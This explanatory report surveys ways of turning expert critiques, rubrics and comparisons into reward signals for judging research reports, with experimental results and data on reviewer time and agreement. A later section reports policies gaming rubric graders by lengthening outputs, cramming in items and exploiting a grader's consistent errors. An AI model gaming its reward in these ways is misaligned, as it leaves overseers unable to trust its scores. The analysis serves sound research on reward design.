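Keypoint-F1 depends on three counts: m keypoints that the critique states correctly, u that it leaves out and e that it gets wrong. The formula is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

The table shows how it would apply to a critique of reports A and B.

| Keypoint | What the critique contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A's test questions reword its training questions | The same point | Matched |
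| B's data are clean | The same point | Matched |
| A's conclusion is stronger than its data | Nothing about this | Missing |
| B gives the uncertainty of its main result | A claim that B gives no uncertainty | Incorrect |

Here m = 2, u = 1 and e = 1, so Keypoint-F1 is 4 / (4 + 1 + 2), or about 0.57, and the reward for a correct verdict is 1.29. If the critique had left out uncertainty, the score would have been 4/6, or 0.67, and the reward 1.33, so a false statement lowers the reward more than an omission does. Reasons that aren't on the list don't lower the reward, so the reward model isn't penalised for including a point the expert missed. It isn't penalised for padding either, but its assessments were about as long as those of models trained in other ways.

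These small differences matter because training strengthens the assessments whose reward is above the average for their group of eight. A model trained only on verdicts learns nothing from a pair when all eight verdicts are right, since every assessment gets a reward of 1. The same is true when all eight are wrong, which is why the method includes the revision in step 5.

#### Results with 12,000 critiques

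Li and colleagues used 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques from HelpSteer3-Preference. They trained two base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma3-12B, and averaged accuracy over seven tests.

| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques and verdicts | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Rewarding verdicts only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
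| RC-GRPO, an earlier way to reward matching reasons | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH beat verdict-only training by about three points on both base models. With test sets of this size, each average has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the gain is probably real. RM-NLHF finished 0.3 points above verdict-only training on Qwen3-4B and 0.2 points below it on Gemma3-12B, and both differences could be due to chance. The RM-NLHF results come from a rival team's version, which used a third as many critiques as the original experiment. Still, they show that using written critiques in training is not enough to improve results reliably.

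Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the critiques was the least effective way to use them, and left the model worse than with no training. NVIDIA had similarly found that a reward model became less accurate when it learned to write annotators' justifications. Critiques seem more useful for grading the model's reasons than as examples for it to copy.

RC-GRPO came close to verdict-only training with a fifth as many pairs. Li and colleagues didn't train a model on the same 12,000 pairs with verdicts alone, so we can't tell whether the critiques made up for the missing pairs or the other 48,000 choices added little.

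EnGRICH also made right verdicts with wrong reasons less common. On Gemma3-12B, 17% of correct verdicts had a flawed critique, compared with 26% when the researchers removed the reward for matching keypoints. Training a chatbot with the EnGRICH reward model raised the share of test prompts with strict instructions that it followed correctly from 84.8% to 87.1%, while training with the verdict-only reward model lowered it to 83.7%.

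#### How much came from the human critiques

When Li and colleagues stopped training the list-writing helper after it had initially learned from the critiques, Gemma3-12B's average score fell from 70.3 to 66.7, below verdict-only training. Qwen3-4B's fell from 69.2 to 66.2, barely above verdict-only training. The lists were apparently useful only because the helper kept learning from the full dataset, where most pairs had no critique.

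Another variant rewarded reasons only on the 12,000 critiqued pairs, much like the naive mix that failed in the RM-NLHF experiment. Unlike that mix, it did about as well as verdict-only training on Gemma3-12B and 1.3 points better on Qwen3-4B. Having critiques for only some pairs therefore doesn't always harm training, but most of EnGRICH's advantage came from extending them to the other pairs.

In the most direct test of the critiques, the researchers kept all 60,000 pairs and choices the same but supplied 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 critiques. Accuracy and critique quality rose consistently with the number of critiques, and even a limited number helped. This design suits long reports because it measures what a critique adds to a pair that someone has already read and judged.

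However, adding human critiques also added training data from a stronger model, because Qwen3.7-Max turned each critique into keypoints and labels. With no critiques, the helpers received none of this data and started from the untrained base model. Li and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of the stronger model, which would require Qwen3.7-Max to write an equal number of keypoint lists without seeing any human critiques.

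### From critiques to expert hours

Neither the RM-NLHF paper nor the EnGRICH paper reports how long the critiques took to write, so neither shows a gain per hour. For short answers, the extra time could easily cancel the benefit. In the timing experiment with Reddit summaries, a choice took about one minute and a critique took about two minutes longer. At that speed, 12,000 critiques would add 400 hours, enough for 24,000 more choices. EnGRICH would then have to beat a verdict-only model trained on 84,000 pairs rather than 60,000. It might well do so, given its three-point lead, but nobody has run the comparison. Annotators also spent more time than this estimate assumes, because at least three people justified their choice for every pair.

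The case for critiques is much stronger with long reports. An expert who reads for two hours and then takes five minutes to write down the decisive reasons would judge about 4% fewer pairs in the same time. Critiques would make up for that loss even if each added only a little training signal. Fifty words may be enough, because both methods reduce a critique to a few decisive points. The flaw on page 14, for example, takes one sentence to describe.

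Applying these results to research involves two bigger uncertainties. The first is whether experts could write enough critiques. The smallest number above zero that Li and colleagues tested was 3,000, and reading that many pairs of research reports would take 6,000 hours. An expert team might produce 50 or 100 critiques, and it's unclear whether a helper model could learn from so few what experts look for. Developers could add them to a large set of critiques on shorter work, but the second uncertainty is whether lessons from that work would transfer. A helper that has learned to spot factual errors in chatbot answers may not have learned to compare test questions with training questions.

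The other uncertainty is length, because Li and colleagues excluded training inputs above 4,096 tokens, while two 30-page reports would run to tens of thousands. EnGRICH also relies on a helper that can predict an expert's points from the reports alone. If the helper misses the flaw on page 14, the flaw won't be on its list, and the reward model can ignore it without losing any reward. A critique still helps directly on the pair that the expert read, but what the helper can find limits the signal on every other pair.

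### Training the policy on comments directly

Developers can also use critiques to train the policy itself. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt a task, gave it a critique and had it try again. They aimed to improve the model's first attempts, made without a critique, because users usually want a good answer the first time.

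Song and colleagues tested two ways to train a model with written critiques. The first, self-distillation, trains the model to produce its improved second answer straight from the original prompt. Each second answer counts in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average reward for first answers. If 30% of first answers succeed, the difference for a successful second answer is 0.7. Comparing second answers with one another would give no signal once they all succeeded, even if most first answers still failed. The second method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique as well as to earn rewards.

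The table compares first attempts after ordinary training on rewards with first attempts after each method. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about who is lying, and MATH500 is a set of competition problems. A language model scored the stories.

| Task | Rewards only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path through a grid or graph | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
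| MATH500 | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Short stories (score from 1 to 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Self-distillation worked less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. This agrees with the theory that explaining an error is more useful than only saying that the answer is wrong.

But Qwen3-235B wrote all of this feedback, not a person. It is far larger than the 8-billion-parameter model that received the feedback, so some of the improvement may reflect the larger model's ability to solve the tasks. The method also needs a reward for every attempt. A program can compute one for a logic puzzle, but a research report would need a reward model or an expert to score it.

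In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave a model several of its failed attempts at once, along with critiques of each, again written by Qwen3-235B, and had it write a better answer. If all the original attempts had failed, a successful new answer replaced one of them in training. They report a 2.2-fold gain in "sample efficiency", measured in training steps rather than human hours. On one chatbot test, for example, the model needed 80 steps to match the final score of ordinary training. However, each step involved writing a second set of answers as well as the first.

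People couldn't easily write the critiques themselves, because both methods need new ones as the policy produces new attempts. If each attempt were a 30-page report, every critique would take another hour of reading. Experts would have to teach a model to write the critiques instead. NVIDIA did this for chatbot answers with its longer human comments, as Wang and colleagues describe in the paper on that dataset. They trained one model to comment on answers and another to revise the answers using those comments. The human comments covered 81,642 responses, with up to three comments on each.

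## Rubrics written by experts and applied by models

An expert can also state a standard directly, by writing a rubric for a task and leaving the marking to a language model. With the invented times from the earlier example, marking a report by hand takes 70 minutes, so 100 reports take about 117 hours. If writing the rubric takes eight hours, the expert spends only those eight hours, whether the model marks 10 reports or 10,000.

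Marking 100 reports produces training data, from which a reward model might learn something that applies to other tasks. A rubric and a model that applies it already form a reward model, but only for one task. This reward model can score outputs that nobody has read, including those the policy produces late in training, when they no longer resemble anything the experts judged. Scoring is then limited only by the number of tasks that have a rubric.

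### From marks to a reward

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, give a typical formula for turning marks into a score. Their rubrics test "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. Each criterion has a weight w between −5 and 5, with negative weights for faults and the largest weights for things that make or break a report. The mark m is 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Then

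score = (sum of w × m over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights).

A perfect report scores 1, and a bad enough one scores below 0. The table shows an invented rubric for the honesty experiment, with marks for reports A and B.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions are independent of training questions | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Compares the trained chatbot with the original | 4 | 1 | 1 |
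| Gives the uncertainty of the main result | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Proposes a follow-up experiment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conclusion is stronger than the data | −4 | 1 | 0 |

The positive weights add up to 13. Report A scores (4 + 3 + 1 − 4) / 13, or 0.31, and report B scores 12/13, or 0.92. If the four positive criteria counted equally and the rubric had no negative one, the reports would tie, because each meets three of the four.

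Rubric marks for reports A and B give more information than a preference for B, because the preference can be worked out from the marks but not the other way round. Five yes/no marks on each report have 1,024 possible combinations, and preferring B rules out only those in which A does at least as well. A preference derived from marks can still be wrong if the weights are poor or the rubric leaves out something the expert cares about.

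### Rubrics extracted from published papers

A published paper already contains much of what a rubric for its research question needs, because its authors had to work out what a good study of that question involves. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used this to train a model to write research plans. They worked mostly at Meta, and no expert wrote any of their rubrics. The method has five steps:

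1. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick reads a paper and writes up to three research goals based on its insights. For each goal, it also writes 15 rubric items and a reference solution.
2. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet cuts each list to the best 10 items and keeps the best of the three goals.
3. The model in training, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, writes eight plans for the goal without seeing the rubric.
4. A frozen copy of the same model grades each plan with the rubric and reference solution in front of it. For each item, it lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violates, such as giving specific details or avoiding needless cost. The plan satisfies an item only if the list is empty.
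5. The reward is the share of items satisfied, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required formatting.

A plan that satisfies seven of ten rubric items earns 0.7, but the same plan at 800 words earns −0.3. The model can usefully grade its own work because checking a plan against a list of requirements is easier than coming up with the requirements. The machine learning training set had 6,872 goals, each from a different conference paper.

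#### What the experts thought of the plans

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained model with plans from the original one. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes allotted per judgement, which gives the study's figure of 225 hours. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgements. The abstract gives this as 70% of goals, but the results section gives it as 70% of individual judgements. On a scale from 1 to 10, the trained model's plans averaged 7.9 and the original's 7.3.

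The improvement was uneven. Experts favoured the trained model in 77% of judgements about meeting the goal's requirements and 73% of those about soundness. But they favoured it in only 44% of judgements about how clear the plan was to follow and 36% of those about feasibility, because its plans had become more complicated.

The same experts also marked both plans against the rubric, which makes this one of the few studies to collect both preferences and rubric marks from experts on research. Goel and colleagues told them not to revise their preferences after seeing the rubric. The trained model's plans satisfied 79.8% of rubric items and the original model's satisfied 73.8%, so the experts favoured the trained model in both formats.

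The rubric marks separated the plans less clearly than the experts' preferences did. With ten items per rubric, a gap of six percentage points is 0.6 of an item, so the marks may often have tied or differed by a single item even when the expert had a definite preference. One reason is that the experts passed an item if the plan addressed it at all, despite instructions to be strict. Goel and colleagues don't report how often experts preferred the plan that satisfied more items, which would be the most direct test of whether rubric marks can replace a choice.

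They also don't report agreement between experts, but the number of unanimous verdicts gives some indication of it. All three experts agreed on 33 goals, choosing the trained model for 31 and the original for 2. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model on any goal, about 37 verdicts would have been unanimous. So the experts seem to have agreed little about which particular plans were better, beyond a general preference for the trained model. Tied scores may have lowered the number of unanimous verdicts. The verdicts weren't just random, though, because the majority choice matched OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking's choice 75% of the time (kappa 0.44).

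The study did not time the two formats separately. In 45 minutes, an expert read two plans of up to 750 words, compared them on five criteria, gave two overall scores and a confidence rating, and wrote a short justification. The expert then rated the quality of ten rubric items and marked both plans on each. That makes 38 judgements, or about 70 seconds each if the total time, including reading, is divided evenly. The judgements probably took longer than the reading because the plans were so short, but with a 30-page report the reading would take longer.

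The experts considered 84% of the rubric items at least necessary for a good plan. This suggests that a model could draft rubrics for experts to edit, which should be faster than writing them from scratch. However, nobody asked the experts what the rubrics had left out, and omissions could matter more than a few unnecessary items.

#### Whether the rubrics caused the improvement

Goel and colleagues trained a smaller model with the full method and with parts of it removed, and had Claude 4 Sonnet grade the results. The original model satisfied 12.0% of items, and full training raised this to 29.7%. Training reached 20.9% without the goal-specific rubrics and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Imitating the reference solutions lowered the score to 3.4%.

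This test favours training on rubrics because it scored the plans with the same kind of rubric. As a check, the researchers had three language models compare the plans directly. These judges preferred the fully trained model's plans to those of the model trained without specific rubrics 63% of the time, so the benefit of the rubrics doesn't seem to be limited to rubric scores.

Training on medical goals also improved plans for machine-learning goals by a relative 15%, according to automated grading. A policy can therefore learn something general from task-specific rubrics, even though each rubric is useless for scoring other tasks. But these are only plans, with no data or results to check. A good plan for the honesty experiment would include independent test questions, and the plan for report A may have included them too.

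### What an expert's rubric costs

Sharma and colleagues had people write all the criteria by hand. One person drafted a task and its rubric, a second reviewed them and a third made final changes. The writers had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and chose subjects they knew, but they weren't specialists in each topic. The project produced 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks, about 26 per task, and took more than 2,800 hours.

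That works out at 28 hours per task, or about 65 minutes per criterion. The writing time is probably lower, because the total may include the time nine annotators spent marking 303 reports to check the automated grading. Sharma and colleagues don't break it down. At 70 minutes each, 24 reports could be marked by hand in 28 hours. If all 28 hours were writing time, a rubric would save expert time only if the developer needed marks on more than 24 reports for the same task.

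Rubrics for replicating whole research projects can be far longer. *PaperBench* (2025), an OpenAI test in which AI agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, has 8,316 separately marked requirements, about 416 per paper. The papers' original authors helped write the rubrics, and each rubric took an expert several full days.

Developers may reuse a rubric less than assumed in the arithmetic. Judging by their settings, Goel and colleagues used 64 goals per training step for 100 steps, slightly less than one pass through their training set. Most rubrics would then have scored a single group of eight plans. That was fine for rubrics written by a model, but using an expert's rubrics this way would waste 28 hours of the expert's work. A developer with only a few expert rubrics could return to the same tasks many times, but the policy might then learn what those particular rubrics reward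 instead of how to do better research.

### How reliably models apply the criteria

Applying an existing rubric costs very little. In *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a language model scored AI-written reports against about 300 criteria each, for 27 cents per report. A model had also written the criteria from Wikipedia articles. Each criterion states a fact that a thorough report should include, for example that the 1980 video game *Rogue* gave its name to a genre.

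People agreed closely on whether reports met such criteria. Ten annotators with PhD-level training shared 3,695 pairs of a report and a criterion, drawn from 12 reports. Two of them judged each pair independently, with a kappa of 0.841. A third person settled the disagreements, and the researchers compared three models with the final labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.893 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the possible marks so that a common mark can't dominate.

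On the criteria from Sharma and colleagues, which also cover reasoning, synthesis and unstated requirements, models' agreement with people reached only 0.72 to 0.76. Although partial credit is useful in principle, allowing a "partially satisfied" mark lowered agreement to between 0.53 and 0.57. Huang and colleagues also found that models matched people better on yes/no marks.

How an expert phrases a criterion also matters. Adding short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with people by one to three points. When a language model expanded the criteria with extra qualifications and examples, agreement fell by about 20 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that expansion by a model can't replace careful writing by an expert. That conclusion may be too general, since it rests on one rewriting method, but a developer who lets a model edit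 an expert's rubric should at least check how the edits affect agreement.

Agreement seems to depend most on whether a criterion concerns what a report contains or how good it is. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directly. Two language models checked 989 AI-written financial reports for pieces of analysis that such reports should contain, and for ten kinds of flaw in the arguments, such as calculation errors. The table shows the results alongside those of the two studies already described.

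| Source | What the judges decided | Who the judges were | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Whether the report states a fact | Two people | 0.84 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether the report contains a piece of analysis | Two models | 0.71 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether an argument has a given flaw | Two models | 0.16 (median of ten flaws) |
| Goel and colleagues | Whether the plan satisfies an item | Majority of models, majority of experts | 0.14 to 0.16 |

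These kappas aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different judges and materials. In the last row, much of the disagreement arose because the models were stricter than the experts. The models failed nearly every item the experts failed, but passed only about a third of the items the experts passed. The models enforced all seven guidelines, while the experts mostly checked that the plan addressed the item.

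Experts may be able to improve agreement by replacing a general question about quality with a specific one. For example, a model asked "Is the evaluation sound?" has to decide what could be wrong, so an expert could instead ask it "Do any test questions reword training questions?" Writing such questions is probably the best use of an alignment researcher's hour on a rubric, since a model can already list the obvious sections a report should contain. But a specific question helps only if the researcher thinks of it before reading report A.

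Accurate marks can still produce a poor score if they are combined badly. Three experts rated 72 of the reports in DRBench Pro from 1 to 10 for overall quality. The share of criteria each report satisfied had a Kendall's tau of 0.51 with their ratings. When Huang and colleagues combined the same marks with a formula that rewards both covering many directions and following some of them in depth, tau rose to 0.75. A developer could make this kind of improvement without more expert marks, but would need some overall ratings to find out which formula works.

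### Criteria for more than one task

An expert's work on a rubric would be more useful if the criteria applied to a whole class of tasks. To build rubrics like this, Wang and colleagues sorted 3,079 Chinese financial reports into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and used language models to find the questions that recur within each type. One such question is what advantage a firm has over its competitors and whether that advantage can last, so the rubric requires a comparison with named competitors, whichever firm the report is about.

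Alignment research might have similar types. A rubric for experiments that train a model and test it on new subjects could always include a criterion for independent test questions. But the financial rubrics draw on a median of 30 expert reports per type, and a new research field may not have that many good examples.

#### Learning criteria from 70 comparisons

Developers can also derive general criteria from pairwise choices, much as EnGRICH derives lists of points from critiques. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, describe a method, earlier called Auto-Rubric, that trains no model:

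1. A language model reads a pair of answers and the human choice, and writes criteria that would explain the choice.
2. A model judges the pair using those criteria. If it picks the wrong answer, the criteria go back for revision.
3. After every ten pairs, software selects a varied subset of all the criteria so far and discards near-duplicates.
4. When new pairs stop adding variety, a model organises the remaining criteria under a few headings.

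The third step represents each criterion as a list of numbers that captures its meaning. If E is the matrix of these lists for n criteria, the software chooses criteria to maximise

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n)),

where ε is a tolerance. C is larger when the criteria point in different directions. For two criteria of unit length with ε² = 0.5, it is 0.69 if they are unrelated and 0.55 if they are identical. Dividing by n penalises additions that bring little variety, so C eventually falls and the process stops. In the main experiment it stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria under five headings.

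Guided by these criteria, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model built on the same base and trained on 26 million pairs. Xie and colleagues describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data, but their own baselines suggest a more modest interpretation.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
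| Qwen3-8B with no criteria | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with a hand-written general prompt | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with criteria from an earlier method | 79.7% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with criteria from 70 pairs | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 90.9% |

Without any preference pairs, Qwen3-8B matched the Skywork model on average, and with a hand-written prompt it beat Skywork on RewardBench 2. Most of the 370,000-fold reduction therefore comes from what Qwen3-8B had learned before anyone gave it criteria. The 70 pairs raised its average by 2.8 points, almost the same gain as the earlier method for deriving criteria from preferences produced. A better scalar reward model still scored more than six points higher.

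The human choices may not have mattered much either. When the pairs came from a dataset that GPT-4 had scored, the average was 84.4%, only 0.2 points lower. If a model's choices work as well as people's, the criteria are probably ones that models can already apply, such as accuracy and clarity.

Needing only 70 pairs would still be attractive for long reports, because experts could compare them in about 140 hours if each report took an hour to read. But Xie and colleagues learned their criteria from general chat and acknowledge that these may miss the nuances of specialised fields. Experts' choices between research reports might contain more that a model doesn't already know than choices in general chat do. A model would also have to work out from the choice alone that B won because of page 14. Its check in step 2 would accept any criterion that happens to favour B, including a preference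 for shorter reports.

### What happens when a policy trains on a rubric

A rubric that ranks existing reports well can still be a bad training target, because training changes the policy's reports in ways that raise their scores. The most obvious way is to make them longer, which gives them more chances to satisfy each item. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, length correlated with score at about 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three systems. Goel and colleagues saw plans grow so much in early experiments that they added the 750-word limit.

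Some of the link between length and score is legitimate, because covering more ground takes more words. Wang and colleagues tested whether padding raises scores by adding 40% irrelevant text to 30 reports, and found no detectable gain. The test could have missed effects of up to about three points, and it didn't include padding that was on topic but uninformative. Huang and colleagues set a common target of 1,200 words for seven models. Cutting the longest reports nearly in half lowered their score from 49.1% to 43.3%, but two models whose reports were about equally long still differed by almost ten points.

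A word limit stops the growth but doesn't remove the incentive to cram in items. Goel and colleagues found superfluous details in the plans produced late in training, and these may have misled the grader. The policy that Xie and colleagues trained on choices made with their rubric didn't depend on length in this way. Its win rate on one chatbot test rose from 54.2% to 57.0% after a correction for style, while the win rate of a policy trained with a Skywork model fell from 55.1% to 50.3%. Explicit criteria such as conciseness may have helped, since an expert can write a preference for brevity into a rubric.

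#### Covering a point without getting it right

A report can mention everything on a list and still be wrong, so RubricAtlas scores completeness separately from the validity of the arguments. When the researchers deleted the passages that answered a question, the completeness score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21, as it should. But a report still gets full completeness marks for comparing a firm with named competitors, even if the figures are false.

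Wang and colleagues left validity out of the score because the two models disagreed so much about it, with one finding 11,956 flaws and the other 6,719. This is sensible for a test that compares systems, since an unreliable validity mark would make the ranking depend on the choice of judge. But it is a serious problem for training, because a policy rewarded only for completeness would be rewarded for stating the uncertainty of its main result even if it calculated that uncertainty incorrectly.

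Negative criteria can close part of the gap. In the rubric for reports A and B, the weight of −4 cancels the points A gained by including a comparison. But someone still has to judge correctly whether A's conclusion is stronger than its data, and models are least reliable at this kind of judgement.

#### Merit that nobody expected

Anyone who writes a rubric in advance has to guess what good work will look like. One of the goals in the study by Goel and colleagues was to improve the documentation that language models use to operate software tools. A rubric item required the original paper's solution, a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools, so a plan with a different and better idea would lose that mark.

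Drawing on more experts makes a rubric depend less on one person's approach. In RubricAtlas, a single expert report typically covers 54% of the questions that recur across reports of its type, while three reports together cover 79% and ten cover 96%. The choice of expert also affects the results. Using only the questions from each task's source report raised scores by 10.5 points and noticeably changed the ranking of the ten AI systems.

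However, even a larger group of experts can't anticipate an idea that none of them has had. Experts still need to read some outputs, because they can recognise an unexpected strength in a finished report and add a criterion for it. The researcher could also have included the flaw on page 14 if they had written the rubric after reading a few reports.

#### One mistake in every score

A model that misunderstands a criterion can repeat the mistake on every output, whereas an expert who misjudges one report affects only one label. A policy in training will move towards whatever the model wrongly rewards. Goel and colleagues observed this with cost and effort: the grader's marks for efficiency rose during training, while Claude 4 Sonnet's marks for the same quality fell, and the human experts later judged the plans less feasible. After about 120 steps, Claude's overall scores also stopped keeping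 pace with the grader's, so the researchers used the policy from step 100.

Consistent grading errors are dangerous when they favour one kind of report over another. If a model is equally strict with all outputs, their order stays the same, and training methods that compare outputs within a group cancel out the strictness. The two models in RubricAtlas gave scores eight points apart on average, but ranked the ten systems almost identically, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87.

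Repetition also makes such errors easier to find. If 30% of a model's passes on a criterion are wrong, an expert who checks ten of them at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one error. The expert can then rewrite the criterion and have the model mark every output again. If the model cites the passage behind each mark, as in RubricAtlas, the expert may not have to read all ten reports in full. But the expert has to read beyond the cited passage when the evidence against a mark is elsewhere in the report, for example when page 3 promises new test questions and page 14 contains the old ones.

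## How long experts take to judge research, and a budget of 100 hours

Experts have to read a report before giving feedback in any format, and the examples so far have assumed that reading takes an hour. Several groups have recorded how long experts spend judging research and professional work. Their figures give a realistic total for reading and judging together, but don't separate the two.

### Measured times

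In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 79 language-technology researchers review research proposals. Experts wrote some of the proposals (about 900 words each), and an AI system wrote the others (about 1,200 words each). Reviewers gave each proposal five scores with written reasons. Reviews took 31.7 minutes on average and ranged from 5 minutes to two hours.

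In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 recruited researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out one proposal and wrote a paper of at least four pages. Reviewers who received the paper and its code took 52.5 minutes on average, with a median of 45. An hour is therefore probably too short for a careful reading of 30 pages. But review time doesn't rise in proportion to length, since reviewing a paper with code took only two-thirds longer than reviewing a proposal, which is far less material.

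The longest times come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional work from 44 occupations. People from each occupation ranked two or more pieces of work, such as documents, spreadsheets or slides, and justified the ranking. Each piece would take a professional about seven hours to produce. Comparisons took over an hour on average. When an expert was new to a task, the average time logged by the software was 109 minutes, including reading the request and any reference files.

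Expertise affects speed too. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* reports a 2020 survey of people who reviewed proposals for telescope time. Of those who responded, 41 said they spent 15 to 30 minutes per proposal, 62 said 30 to 45, and 44 said longer. For proposals in their own field, 69 said they needed less time and 15 said they needed more.

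The research group Epoch AI judges AI systems on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They take more work to evaluate than most standard benchmarks, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In October, the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's rubric. The November results suggest that the extra work is worthwhile. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of many benchmarks, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

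### How often experts agree

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the 2014 experiment, which used 170 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 experiment, in which the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23.0% of 882 papers. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

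The 23.0% disagreement rate includes 118 papers that were counted as agreements but that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without them, the rate is 26.6%. Huang (2026) uses this second figure in *The Review Lottery* to check a statistical estimate based on public reviews. Huang estimates that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers for nine years of ICLR, another large conference.

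The two NeurIPS committees' average scores correlated at about 0.58. If each committee had three or four reviewers per paper, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a single reviewer a reliability of 0.25 to 0.31, and reaching 0.80 would take 9 to 12 reviewers per paper. By comparison, one rubric marking of a half-page school essay had a reliability of about 0.5.

Other studies measure how often judges agree about which of two pieces of work is better, or whether a piece is good or bad. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers in half, used one half's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the proposals, and checked whether the other half agreed. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares reviewers' scores for pairs of papers, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences.

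| Work judged | Kind of agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | Best or worst quarter | 56.1% |
| Papers at 46 conferences | Better of two | 61.0% |
| NeurIPS 2021 papers | Best or worst quarter | 66.0% |
| Professional work in GDPval | Better of two, with ties counted as half | 70.8% |
| ICLR 2024 papers on language models | Best or worst quarter | 71.9% |

Random guessing would give 50% in most of these rows. The 61.0% is probably lower than experts would achieve if they compared the same two papers directly, because different people scored each paper. Some easy cases raise the GDPval figure, since experts agreed most about work by weaker models. Proposals seem harder to judge than finished papers, perhaps because they have no results.

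These figures give a rough idea of how often a single expert is right. Suppose one report in each pair is better, and every expert picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 61.0% implies that each is right about 73% of the time, and agreement of 70.8% implies about 82%.

Changing the feedback format does little about this limit, because every label comes from the same reading. An expert who misses an error on page 14 of report A may prefer A to B, rank it first, pass it on the rubric, label its data step as correct and write a critique that praises the experiment. A more detailed format helps only if it makes the expert read differently or records something another person can check.

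Disagreement also limits how well developers can test a reward model. If experts are right 73% of the time, a perfect reward model would match a single expert's choices only 73% of the time.

### Scores and rankings from the same reviewers

Peer review also provides a rare comparison of scores and rankings by the same experts. In 2016, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) had reviewers score papers from 1 to 5 for quality, novelty, impact and clarity. After the review process, the organisers asked each reviewer to rank all the papers they had reviewed. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports the results.

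On each quality, a reviewer gave two papers the same score more than 30% of the time. Ties were even more common among the best papers, where finer distinctions would be most useful. The guidelines reserved scores of 3 or more for the top 30% of papers, but nearly 60% of scores were that high. A ranking avoids both problems, though it can't show that all of a reviewer's papers were poor.

Reviewers agreed with each other about as much when ranking papers as when scoring them. This is mildly encouraging for rankings, because the analysis of scores excluded ties, while the rankings also had to order papers that a reviewer might have scored equally. The samples were small, with roughly 500 to 700 cases each. When a reviewer's median scores for two papers differed, the scores put the papers in the same order as that reviewer's own ranking about 90% of the time.

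In 55 cases, a reviewer scored one paper above another on all four qualities but ranked it lower. In 349 cases, a reviewer reported a "fatal flaw" in one paper but ranked it above a paper with no such flaw. Some of these reviewers may have been careless, and others may have valued something the form didn't cover. A developer who collects both an overall ranking and scores for separate qualities can spot such cases and ask the expert about them, which is why the 2016 analysis recommends collecting both.

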